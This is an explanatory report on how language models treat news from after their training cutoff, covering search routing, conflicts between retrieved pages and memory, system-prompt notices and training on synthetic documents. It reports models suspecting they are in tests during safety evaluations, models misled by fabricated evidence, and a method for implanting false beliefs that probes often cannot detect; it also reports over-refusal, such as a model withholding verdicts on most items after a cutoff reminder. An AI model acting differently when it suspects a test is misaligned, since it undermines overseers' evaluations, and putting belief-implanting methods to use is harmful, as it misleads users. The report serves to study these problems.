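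An analysis of GPT-3.5's errors took into account several features of the claims, including some of the labels, and newer claims were still easier for the model. Those features may therefore not fully explain the difference, and newer claims may be easier to judge for reasons unrelated to any cutoff.

The models could also decline to give a verdict. GPT-4o did so for 43% of the claims, and its accuracy score excludes them. In a later test on claims that referred to events after the cutoff, it gave verdicts on only 917 of 1,970 claims, and 83.5% of those verdicts were right. In RealFactBench, it answered "unknown" for 7.5% of older claims and 29% of recent ones.

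A model can also use general knowledge to refute many false claims about events it has never heard of. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 240 false claims about events after its cutoff. By the model's own account, it could refute 122 of them from general knowledge, such as the fact that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips. It had no basis for judging another 108. General knowledge can rarely confirm a true report in the same way. For example, knowing how governments work doesn't establish that a particular government fell yesterday.

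RealFactBench is therefore the better guide to how models handle recent claims, and its results suggest that most models have little ability to tell true claims from false ones. But neither accuracy nor macro F1 shows how often a model called a true report false. Researchers would need to publish separate results for true claims to show that.

### Models that believe too much

Models also accept false reports, and making them less suspicious would lead them to accept more. In HALLMARK, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the older real papers but missed more than half of the false references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the false references but flagged 70% of the real papers. This trade-off varies, however. In the September run, both Claude models caught about 91% of the false references while flagging around 16% of the real papers.

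Supporting evidence can overcome a model's doubt, even when the evidence is fabricated. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn real news articles into false claims, then asked seven models to rate each claim's credibility from 1 to 5. The claims scored low on their own, but scores rose by an average of 93% when fabricated evidence accompanied them. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, so it might have misled careful readers too.

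These results seem hard to reconcile with a model that rejects genuine articles about a real event. One difference is that Wan and colleagues revised their evidence until it no longer conflicted with widely known facts. A true report of an unprecedented event can't avoid such a conflict, because the event has made something the model learned untrue. An ageing model may therefore be more likely to believe a well-made lie than accurate news.

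Models have many chances to make this kind of error when they read crisis reporting. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six real events, including the 2014 Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. The models saw accurate posts that hinted at a rumour without establishing it, and twelve of the 14 accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% even after a majority vote among five runs or a review by another model. Some of the rumours may have been true, so the study measures how readily models go beyond their evidence more than how often they are wrong. The events also took place long before the models' cutoffs.

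Models differ greatly in how easily false reports mislead them. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) measured how often models recommended something that didn't exist after reading made-up posts about it. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 36% and Qwen3-32B in 76%. Searching again reduced these figures by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

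Models might accept false reports most easily when the reports concern events after the cutoff. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) puts these reports in a separate category because the model has no earlier belief to overcome. That is true of reports about a new company or a minor accident, but a model does have earlier beliefs about a familiar president who is reported to have lost power. HALLMARK also shows that a model can reject a report even when it has no earlier belief, since GPT-5.1 rejected nearly all of the new papers without any stored knowledge that contradicted them. A model's response probably depends on both what it already knows and what the prompt asks it to do.

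### Possible causes in training

Training can change how much weight a model gives to its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes training that led a small Qwen model to present false facts from the prompt as its own knowledge. In one reply, the model dismissed the true fact as outdated. Ordinary post-training might have the opposite effect and make models too suspicious of the prompt, but this is harder to show. The best test would compare one model before and after a particular kind of training, using true and false reports that are equally surprising. None of the studies discussed here does this, so the explanations that follow are conjectures with varying support.

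Kim and colleagues suspect that post-training matters more than a recent cutoff. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than twice as many recent papers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the two have the same stated cutoff. But Pro is the more capable model and may remember more of those papers. Qwen3-235B is better evidence, because it has a later cutoff than either Gemini model and flagged more papers than both.

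One likely influence is training models to correct false premises. Developers don't want a model to agree with whatever a user says, so they reward it for correcting mistakes. When a user contradicts well-known facts, the user is usually wrong, and the training examples will mostly reflect this. A model could learn the simpler rule that anything contradicting its stored knowledge is a mistake, which usually works but fails when the world has changed since training. This would fit the replies that denied Maduro's capture and offered explanations for the user's supposed confusion, though those replies could have other causes.

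Training to resist misinformation could have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues noticed that one model, Moonshot-V1, labelled emotionally charged statements as rumours without supporting evidence. True reports from a crisis are often emotional too. This is a single observation about one model, and the habit could come from pretraining instead, since fact-checking sites often quote dramatic claims to refute them.

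Defences against planted instructions are a less likely cause. Attackers sometimes hide commands in web pages or documents, and developers train models to ignore them. This training might also lead a model to doubt the facts in any document in its prompt. But the studies of false acceptance found that models readily believed fabricated documents, so any such effect can't be very general.

Some training penalises statements about events after a chosen past date. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes a method for making models reason as if that date were the present, which is useful for testing forecasts. A critic marks an answer wrong if it describes a later event as having already happened, though the answer may mention that the event was planned. This is correct for the task, but a model that applied the lesson elsewhere might treat any report from after its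 own cutoff as an error. The method isn't designed to have this effect, and there is no evidence that it does.

The most specific conjecture is that a model learns a high prior for fabrication in training and keeps using it with real users, where it isn't justified. Developers train and test models in invented settings, with fictional companies, made-up news and simulated websites, so the prior is justified there. A report of something unprecedented may look like a scenario a tester would write. Gemini 3's reasoning about supposed simulations fits this conjecture. Its reluctance to accept the current year might fit too, although a fixed default year could also explain that.

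There is good evidence that models suspect they are in a simulation, at least when they are in one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put several in simulated cybersecurity environments. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. Although the services were simulated, all the models except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that they were real. In an earlier report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute notes that some high-stakes tasks probably don't yet occur in ordinary use, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. In a real emergency, the same reasoning would lead it to the wrong conclusion.

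Suspicion is more common in some models and settings than in others. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, models showed signs of suspecting a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single exchange and 6% of hazardous tasks where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning showed no such signs, though a summary can leave things out.

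Evidence from real conversations also counts against a general habit of suspicion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations and handcrafted tests, and found that the model raised the possibility of being tested far more often in the tests. It was apparently responding to features of the situation rather than assuming that a test was likely everywhere. But most real conversations are about ordinary subjects, so a low average rate doesn't rule out strong suspicion in the few where a user reports something unprecedented.

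## Does web search solve the problem?

Web search can give a model news that is minutes old, but its outdated training data can still affect how it uses search. Suppose someone asks a chatbot on the morning of 3 January 2026, "Who is in charge in Venezuela?" The system first decides whether the question needs a search. It writes a query, and a search engine ranks the matching pages and returns a few. The model reads these, weighs them against what it learned in training, and writes an answer. A mistake at any step can produce the outdated answer, Nicolás Maduro.

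### Deciding to search

Chatbots don't search for every prompt, because searching takes time and costs money. Search routing, the decision whether to search, has a built-in weakness because the model uses its stored knowledge to judge whether that knowledge is enough. Maduro had been president since 2013, so a model trained before 2026 has a confident answer to who is president of Venezuela and no obvious reason to search.

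The Tow Center's article in Columbia Journalism Review blames ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured him on routing, the process that decides whether to search the web. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so if the cutoff alone had caused the denial, ChatGPT should have kept giving outdated answers. The Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT decides inconsistently when to search.

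This is a good argument against blaming the cutoff alone, but a model with newer knowledge wouldn't have needed the search, and OpenAI may have intervened between the two tests.

Perplexity explained its own denial differently. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to Columbia Journalism Review, this meant the system used less computing power on the question, so the answer could rest on old data. Neither account identifies what triggered the flag. If the startling claim in the question triggered it, the system would be most likely to rely on old data when the news is most surprising.

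WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center calls them a product defect, because the companies advertise search as the remedy for old training data and users can't see or control whether a question triggers a search. WIRED's phrase fairly describes a model without search, but these products had search, and two of the four answered correctly. A system that doesn't search every time will inevitably make some mistakes about when to search, but this one should have been easy to avoid because the user's question contained the news.

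### How often models search

*Look It Up*, a study from November 2025, noted that there was no standardised test of how well commercial models decide when to search. Two studies from autumn 2026 offer some measurements.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. As far as the researchers know, the news came after the models' cutoffs. Each model had its vendor's search tool and could answer that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general-knowledge questions.

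Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions and answered 38 of those 39 correctly. For 90 of the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it responded that it lacked the information. It may have detected this and still not searched, though it may also decline often in general. The test couldn't reliably measure the other two models' decisions about whether to search, because of faults in how it recorded searches or passed on their results.

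The wording of a question also affects how often models search. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of the questions with a cue and 82% of those without one, Grok 4 Fast for 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small for 34% and 2%. The researchers sorted the questions only after the experiment, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, many questions that people ask in a crisis, such as "Who is in charge in Venezuela?", have no time cue.

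In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users, which covered everyday subjects rather than breaking news. Other language models rated the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5. When a model chose to search, the researchers also had it answer the same prompt with search disabled.

| Model | Prompts searched, of 1,000 | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
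|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search improved accuracy for three of the models but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used it most. This result warrants caution because Amani and colleagues judged each company's data with an older model from that company, such as GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 3.5. If these judges relied on their own stored knowledge, they may have marked accurate recent claims as wrong.

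The differences between models come partly from the instructions their operators give them. Amani and colleagues tested this by swapping published copies of the search instructions between OpenAI models. o4-mini searched the web on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and on 169 with o4-mini's. An operator can make a model search more or less often, but in this test the model itself mattered more.

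A product's settings can override both. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post based on the companies' documentation, reports that in September 2026 Claude users had to switch on search for each conversation, while ChatGPT could start a search unprompted. Such settings change often. A model that would readily search can't do so if the user forgets to turn search on, as Andrej Karpathy did with Gemini 3.

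### From the question to the pages

When a system searches the web, the model usually rewrites the user's message as one or more queries. Amani and colleagues studied this in 171,264 conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words or similar terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so the queries leave out much of what the user wrote. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok.

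Most words in the queries came from the conversation or from earlier search results, and only a small share seemed to come from the model's stored knowledge. But one such word can spoil a query. A model that treats 2025 as the current year might search for "Venezuela president 2025" and get accurate pages about the wrong year. It might also search for "Maduro statement today" when he is no longer in a position to make one. Over successive searches, the models tended to add dates, places and names. This normally helps, but it also makes an outdated assumption more likely to enter the query. The study didn't measure how often that happens.

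The search engine then returns a short list of pages, averaging 14 per query for ChatGPT, about nine for Claude and Grok, and between five and six for DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources for ChatGPT and Grok but didn't appear in Claude's results. When the list is this short, one or two old pages make up a large share of what the model reads. Pages about Maduro's presidency had accumulated on the web for more than a decade, while the first reports of his capture were minutes old.

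The pages may also contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that 25% of open-domain questions brought up contradictory evidence, even when the question was unambiguous. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues, who found contradictory paragraphs for 57% of web queries. The figures probably differ because the studies used different questions and definitions of a contradiction. Hou and colleagues, also cited in *ConflictScore*, found that leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered with too much confidence. During a crisis, an outdated page may name Maduro as president while another reports his capture. To resolve this, a model has to compare the pages' dates rather than count how many pages support each claim, and for that it needs to know roughly what today's date is.

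### When a page contradicts the model

A model may keep its old answer even after reading an accurate page. Researchers have studied this for several years by giving a model a question and a document that contradicts what it learned in training. *ClashEval* (2024) tested six models this way, altering some of the documents to contain a wrong answer. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Kept its own answer when only the document was right | Followed the document when only its own answer was right |
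|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 62.6% |

The models rarely kept a wrong answer and were much more likely to give up a right one. The low rate of keeping wrong answers may not apply to outdated knowledge, because when only the document was right, the model had usually never learned the fact properly, whereas it would have learned thousands of times that Maduro is president. According to the 2025 survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to retrieved text when they are less sure. The first column therefore probably understates how often a model would keep an old belief about a famous leader.

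Implausible text also has less influence. In ClashEval, the further an altered answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly found that less plausible passages were easier to ignore when a task called for the model's own knowledge and the document was only a distraction. However, according to the study, plausibility doesn't consistently predict which source a model will follow. A true report of an unprecedented event is implausible to a model with an old cutoff, so both results still suggest that it would have less influence than ordinary news.

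Other experiments produced very different numbers, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. It starts from two earlier studies. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models one well-written passage supporting a different answer, and the models changed their answer about 96% of the time.

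*Three Regimes* also cites evidence that models almost stop relying on memory when many passages support the same answer. This suggests that a model is most likely to keep its old answer when only one short report is available, and least likely to when the event has received full coverage. The timing of ChatGPT's recovery in January is consistent with this, though routing could explain it just as well. The wording of the task also matters, because a model is being asked for its stored answer when the prompt begins "Based on your own knowledge".

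None of these experiments tested a model with true reports of a real shock. The closest evidence comes from Gemini 3. In Karpathy's conversation, it accepted the date after a search, but in other conversations it treated search results as simulated in its reasoning.

Always trusting the page would make the model easy to mislead, while always trusting memory would defeat the purpose of search. *Don't Pick a Winner* proposes calculating the odds instead. When a page and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right,

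odds that the page is right = π / (1 − π) × E

Here π is the share of retrieved pages that are right in a given deployment, and E is how strongly the details of the case favour the page over the model's memory. Suppose the page is a lone anonymous post, with E = 1/10. If π is 95%, the odds in the page's favour are 1.9 to 1, so it is probably right. If π is 60%, they are 0.15 to 1, so it is probably wrong. A value of π estimated in a quiet month could therefore mislead a model in a crisis, when more pages are wrong. However, the model's memory is also less reliable in a crisis, at least about the people and places involved, which raises the odds that the page is right.

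### Writing the answer

Even after a correct search, a reply may contain outdated information, because models mix retrieved facts with remembered ones. Amani and colleagues split answers into individual claims and checked whether any retrieved page supported each one. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no such support and may have come from stored knowledge. These claims were also less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

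In an answer about a crisis, outdated facts are most likely to remain in these unsupported claims. A reply might correctly report that Maduro has been captured and then use training data to describe a government that no longer exists. A reader who sees links in the answer may assume that they support everything in it.

### The first hours

Search is least reliable just after an event, when accurate pages are few and false ones spread quickly. After Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and old footage circulated while accurate information was scarce. Euronews' *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* reports that many of these posts got millions of views and that Donald Trump and Elon Musk were among those who shared such material. A chatbot that searches social media then can rely on fake evidence even when it correctly confirms that the event happened.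 Some news publishers also block AI companies' crawlers, so a chatbot may be unable to read the best early reporting. None of the tests described here measured how much this matters.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims then circulating. Of 330 answers, 94 repeated false information, 38 gave no real response, and 198 refuted the claim. The claim they repeated most often was that China had secretly flown a military cargo plane into Iran. DW reports that chatbots fail more often on new false claims that are spreading fast, and do better once they find fact-checks.

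Search may have made chatbots more likely to repeat false claims. In NewsGuard's yearly comparison, the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to The Decoder. Chatbots had also stopped declining questions, so the share of answers that refuted the claim rose too, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard attributes the change to the arrival of real-time search, which gave chatbots material to repeat on questions they had previously declined. The companies made many other changes to their models that year, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of search.

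*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Search made models more accurate on questions that had an answer, but less likely to decline to answer questions that had none. In the first hours of a crisis, many questions have no answer yet, such as how many people have died. Models declined more often when the search results themselves indicated that the answer was unknown, so early reports that clearly state what is still unknown could help. Finding no reports at all can also mislead a model, as happened with HALLMARK's database lookups.

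### Why NPR and Full Fact got different results

Two tests published in August 2026 seem to disagree about how well chatbots handle false claims, but they differ in so many ways that both could be right. Huo reports that the chatbots NPR tested with NewsGuard refuted false claims about three-quarters of the time. Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months of its trial and concluded that chatbots can't be relied on to check claims, especially in breaking news.

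| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran | Claims its reporters were checking, mostly about images and video |
| Questions | One neutral and one leading question per story, 30 in all | One neutral question per claim |
| Timing | Mid-July 2026, for stories that first appeared from December 2025 to July | Just before Full Fact published its article, and again afterwards |
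| Systems | Six chatbots with internet access | ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, through the developers' interface |
| Result | About three-quarters refuted | 39 major errors, with no total number of answers |

Timing is probably the most important difference. NewsGuard had written a fact-check for each of NPR's stories, and many of the stories were months old. Full Fact first asked its questions before its own article existed, which is closer to what happens when someone asks about breaking news. When it asked again after publication, one reliable page had improved some of the answers. Every model that had said a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window was real corrected itself. After Full Fact's article about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model got it right, but two other Gemini models didn't.

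Whether web search helps also depends on the kind of claim. Full Fact's published list has 39 entries, 33 of them from before its articles appeared. Of those 33, 27 concern a picture or a video. To judge these, a model may have to work out where a scene was filmed or whether software generated it, and a text search often can't settle either question. NPR's stories were claims in words, such as the false claim that Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled.

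The two organisations also counted differently. NPR counted an answer as a refutation only if it challenged the claim at the start, assessed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Full Fact listed errors but gave no total, so its figures can't show how often the models were wrong. One entry on its list can also cover several models.

The companies objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI pointed out that the test used the developers' interface rather than ordinary ChatGPT, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. These are fair points about what ordinary users would see. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were available, so the retest doesn't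 show how Gemini would have answered in the first hours.

Both tests focus on false claims, but Full Fact's list also includes a case where a model rejected something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated the error after the fact-check was published. The model may not have found the fact-check, or may have found it and still answered wrongly.

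The chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. This suggests that chatbots add some useful scepticism to the pages they find, but the quality of those pages still matters. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as they tend to be in the first hours of a crisis.

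### What search does achieve

Search corrects many errors about recent events. It ended Gemini's dispute with Karpathy and gave the Tow Center a correct answer about Maduro. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's experiment, search raised the share of news questions answered correctly from 37% to 83% for GPT-5 mini and from 24% to 83% for Grok 4 Fast. The highest achievable score may be somewhat below 100%, because some questions referred to an unnamed article or had a wrong answer key. Most of the questions were about routine news, such as a fall in the price of a metal, so the models had little reason to disbelieve what they found.

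Chatbots are also searching more often. Amani and colleagues found that the share of responses involving a search rose on all four platforms, and that newer reasoning models searched more than older ones. But GPT-5.3-chat, released in March 2026, ran searches on far fewer of the 1,000 test prompts than the older GPT-4.1-mini or o4-mini. Across all the donated conversations, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of exchanges and Claude in under 3%, though many of the other exchanges surely didn't need a search.

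Chatbots still give some outdated answers even though they search the web more. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a benchmark Full Fact published in October 2026, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first report analyses 22 questions and finds that many answers were accurate and reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure.

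### Assumptions that never prompt a search

Web search leaves many outdated beliefs uncorrected because the system doesn't recognise them as questions to look up. Suppose a company asks an assistant to draft a letter to Venezuela's president about a contract. The assistant might look up the contract law and still address the letter to Maduro, because it treats the president's name as known and the request doesn't mention the news that would prompt a check.

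Full Fact recorded a similar case. Grok correctly said that the UK hadn't banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but attributed a false quotation to him. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its article, Grok corrected the quotation but claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor. In the broadcasters' 2025 audit, DW found an assistant that still named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. Researchers have mostly measured whether models search when someone asks them about the news. None of these studies measures how often an unchecked assumption gets into a letter, a plan or a piece of software, which is harder to do.

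Search doesn't help a model that can't reach the internet. Some organisations run models on closed networks for security, people run downloadable ones on their own computers, and developers who build on a company's model may leave its search tool off. Their only information about events after training is what someone puts in the prompt. A crisis can also cut off a model that normally has access, because wars and disasters damage networks and governments sometimes shut them down. The model would then have to rely on its weights, which predate the crisis.

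## Can a model be updated or trained for events it has not seen?

If a model can't search, an operator can write new facts into the system prompt. A developer can train new facts into the weights, or train the model to expect that the world has changed. Faster remedies tend to change less. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | What it changes | Time to deploy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
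| Fact in the system prompt | The text the model reads | Minutes | Events nobody added, and products with a different prompt |
| Training on synthetic documents | Weights, for one set of facts | Hours or days | Whatever the documents leave out |
| Continued pretraining on recent text | Weights, across many subjects | Weeks or months | Events after the new text ends |
| Training an expectation of change | How the model treats unfamiliar news | Before release | The facts of the event |

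### Facts in the system prompt

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps, and one of them covers news from after the model's cutoff. On 12 June 2026 the company suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has reliable knowledge only to the end of May, so its prompt, reproduced in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), includes a short, dated account of the suspension. Anthropic says there that the model knows of these events "only from this notice" and instructs it to confirm them if asked. The model should also search for newer information when it can, since the notice will go out of date too. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts, quoted the notice on his blog on 9 August.

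A model's stated cutoff is a poor guide to which facts its prompt needs. The February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), included a note that Donald Trump was president, even though it gave the model's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2025, four months after his inauguration. Willison explains that the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, partly because it had learned about his false claim to have won in 2020. The January prompt for Opus 4.5 had the same stated cutoff but no such note, so the date alone can't explain why Opus 4.6 needed one.

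For other news, Anthropic's general rule is that Opus 5 should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from today, and should neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't verify without search. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the same rule with a June cutoff. A chatbot that followed this rule would not have told users that the capture of Nicolás Maduro never happened. But it might withhold a useful answer from someone who had supplied good evidence, much as the cutoff reminder in HALLMARK led GPT-5.1 to stop giving verdicts on most references.

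System prompts solve only part of the problem. The only post-cutoff news in the Opus 5 prompt is the export-control suspension and details of Anthropic's newer products, so if a user mentions a coup, the model has only the general rule to follow. Anthropic also states that these prompts don't apply to its API, so other companies that use the API to build products on its models have to write their own notices.

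A model may also drop a fact given in its prompt when someone challenges it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a Claude model write 20 system prompts for each of 24 false facts, making them as convincing as possible, and kept the best one for each fact. With these prompts, Meta's Llama 3.3 used the facts in ordinary tasks, but it often dropped them when the researchers told it to reason from first principles or when another model argued against them over four turns. The model was right to drop false facts, and it might keep believing a true notice more often because the arguments against it would be weaker. However, a user who insists that a notice is fake might still persuade the model to reject it.

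### Training on newer text

Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training with text from after the old cutoff. The quarterly Twitter models in TimeLMs and the updated Dutch model RobBERT-2022 are early examples. Every product that runs the updated model gets the new facts.

The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text overwrites older knowledge. The same weights store old and new facts, and training on recent text rewards only better predictions of recent text. To limit the damage, developers can mix in older text, change the weights in smaller steps, or train only a small set of added weights. In an assistant, further pretraining can also weaken behavior learned in post-training, such as following instructions. The developer may then have to repeat part of the post-training and the safety tests, which adds to the delay.

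Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, measured how closely such training ties a model to its period. They trained copies of T5, a Google language model, on text from single years and tested each copy on the other years. Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the gap between the training and test years grew, whether the test text was older or newer, so a copy trained on 2016 news did worse on 2012 news than a copy trained on 2012 news. Because this comparison is between specialised copies, it doesn't show that the extra training made the model lose anything it knew before. Copies trained on single months also did relatively well on the same month of other years.

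Nylund and colleagues then did arithmetic on the weights. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the time vector for a year is the change that training on that year produced:

τ(year) = θ(trained on that year) − θ(original)

To get a model for a year in between, they added a mixture of two time vectors to the original weights:

θ(new) = θ(original) + α × τ(early year) + (1 − α) × τ(late year)

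For example, they trained one model to identify a politician's party from 2015 tweets and another to do so from 2020 tweets. On tweets from the years between, the two models scored 68.9 and 69.7, while models trained on the right year scored 83.4. Averaging the two models equally, without further training, closed more than half of that gap, with a score of 77.7. The same averaging barely helped on news summaries.

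To move a model forward in time, they took a model trained for a task in an early year and added the difference between two general time vectors, one for the later year and one for the earlier:

τ(task, late) ≈ α₁ × τ(task, early) + α₂ × τ(text, late) − α₃ × τ(text, early)

This usually helped more the further ahead the target year was. However, Nylund and colleagues tried many combinations of the three α values and reported the best result, and they were surprised to find that adjusting α₁ alone could also help. Some of the gain may therefore be unrelated to time.

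The method also needs text from the target year. Mixing works when the missing period resembles the periods before and after it, and a crisis resembles them least. Mixing models from 2018 and 2019, for example, would not have produced a model that could interpret the word "Covid".

Another approach is to edit individual facts in the model's weights. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a method that replaces one item in a simple statement, such as the name of a country's capital. To describe more complicated events, they broke each story into many such statements. The edited models learned fragments of the stories but mostly failed to use them in related tasks, and more rewordings of each statement didn't reliably help. This is a serious weakness in a crisis such as a coup, which changes who governs, which laws apply and which embassies are open all at once.

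### Synthetic documents about a new fact

Training on synthetic documents worked much better in the same study. Slocum and colleagues first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a chosen fact is true. A language model then proposed many kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and wrote and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

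Writing all 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one small model and $16 with another. The documents averaged about 500 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and the trained model usually began to treat a fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 of them, or one to five million tokens. Paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but varied documents worked better when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere, for instance when writing software for an oven after training on a false baking temperature.

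Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly the models held these facts. They told a model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against it. They also trained probes on a smaller Llama model. These simple classifiers read the model's internal activations to separate the implanted falsehoods from true facts.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenges? | Could a probe detect it? |
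|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

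Longer reasoning made little difference. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B kept the implanted facts even when it was prompted to look for contradictions and reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens. The obvious falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

Models learn implausible facts less well. On most measures, the probability that the model gave to a false fact before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training worked. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted the result less well. Implausible facts also needed more distinct documents. For one obvious falsehood, 80% of the model's answers fitted it after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% after training on 2,000 documents repeatedly.

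This doesn't settle what would happen with an unprecedented event. The capture of a president is improbable but not impossible, so it probably resembles the false news stories in the table more than the false law of gravity. But the experiment didn't test the crucial case, which is training a model to believe that a surprising event happened after its cutoff. The researchers instead picked true events from after the cutoff that tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and trained the model on versions in which they had not happened. The implanted story was therefore usually the more plausible one, and before this training, the model already tended to answer in line with it. This suggests that a model with an old cutoff will tend to answer as if an unlikely event had not happened.

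Two further results suggest difficulties. Before this training, the model declined to answer about half of the questions about events after its cutoff because the event was too recent. After training on thousands of documents about the event, it still declined about 20% of the time. One probe also relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed, possibly because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. True reports of a shocking event would also contain many such words, and a model might store them similarly. Slocum and colleagues caution that a different internal representation doesn't necessarily mean disbelief.

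The method also does not protect against error, since it implanted plausible false facts. Its success depended on the documents agreeing with each other and stating the fact directly. Changing how credible the people and institutions in them looked made little difference. A developer who trained on raw reports from the first days of a war could implant a widely repeated rumour as easily as the truth. It would be safer to wait for confirmation and use the system prompt in the meantime.

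### Training an expectation of change

Adding facts one event at a time always leaves the model behind the news. A developer could instead train the model to expect, in general, that people will use it long after its cutoff and that some of the surprising things they report will be true. Anthropic's prompts include part of this as an instruction. They don't show whether the company also trains its models this way, which would help in products that don't use the prompt.

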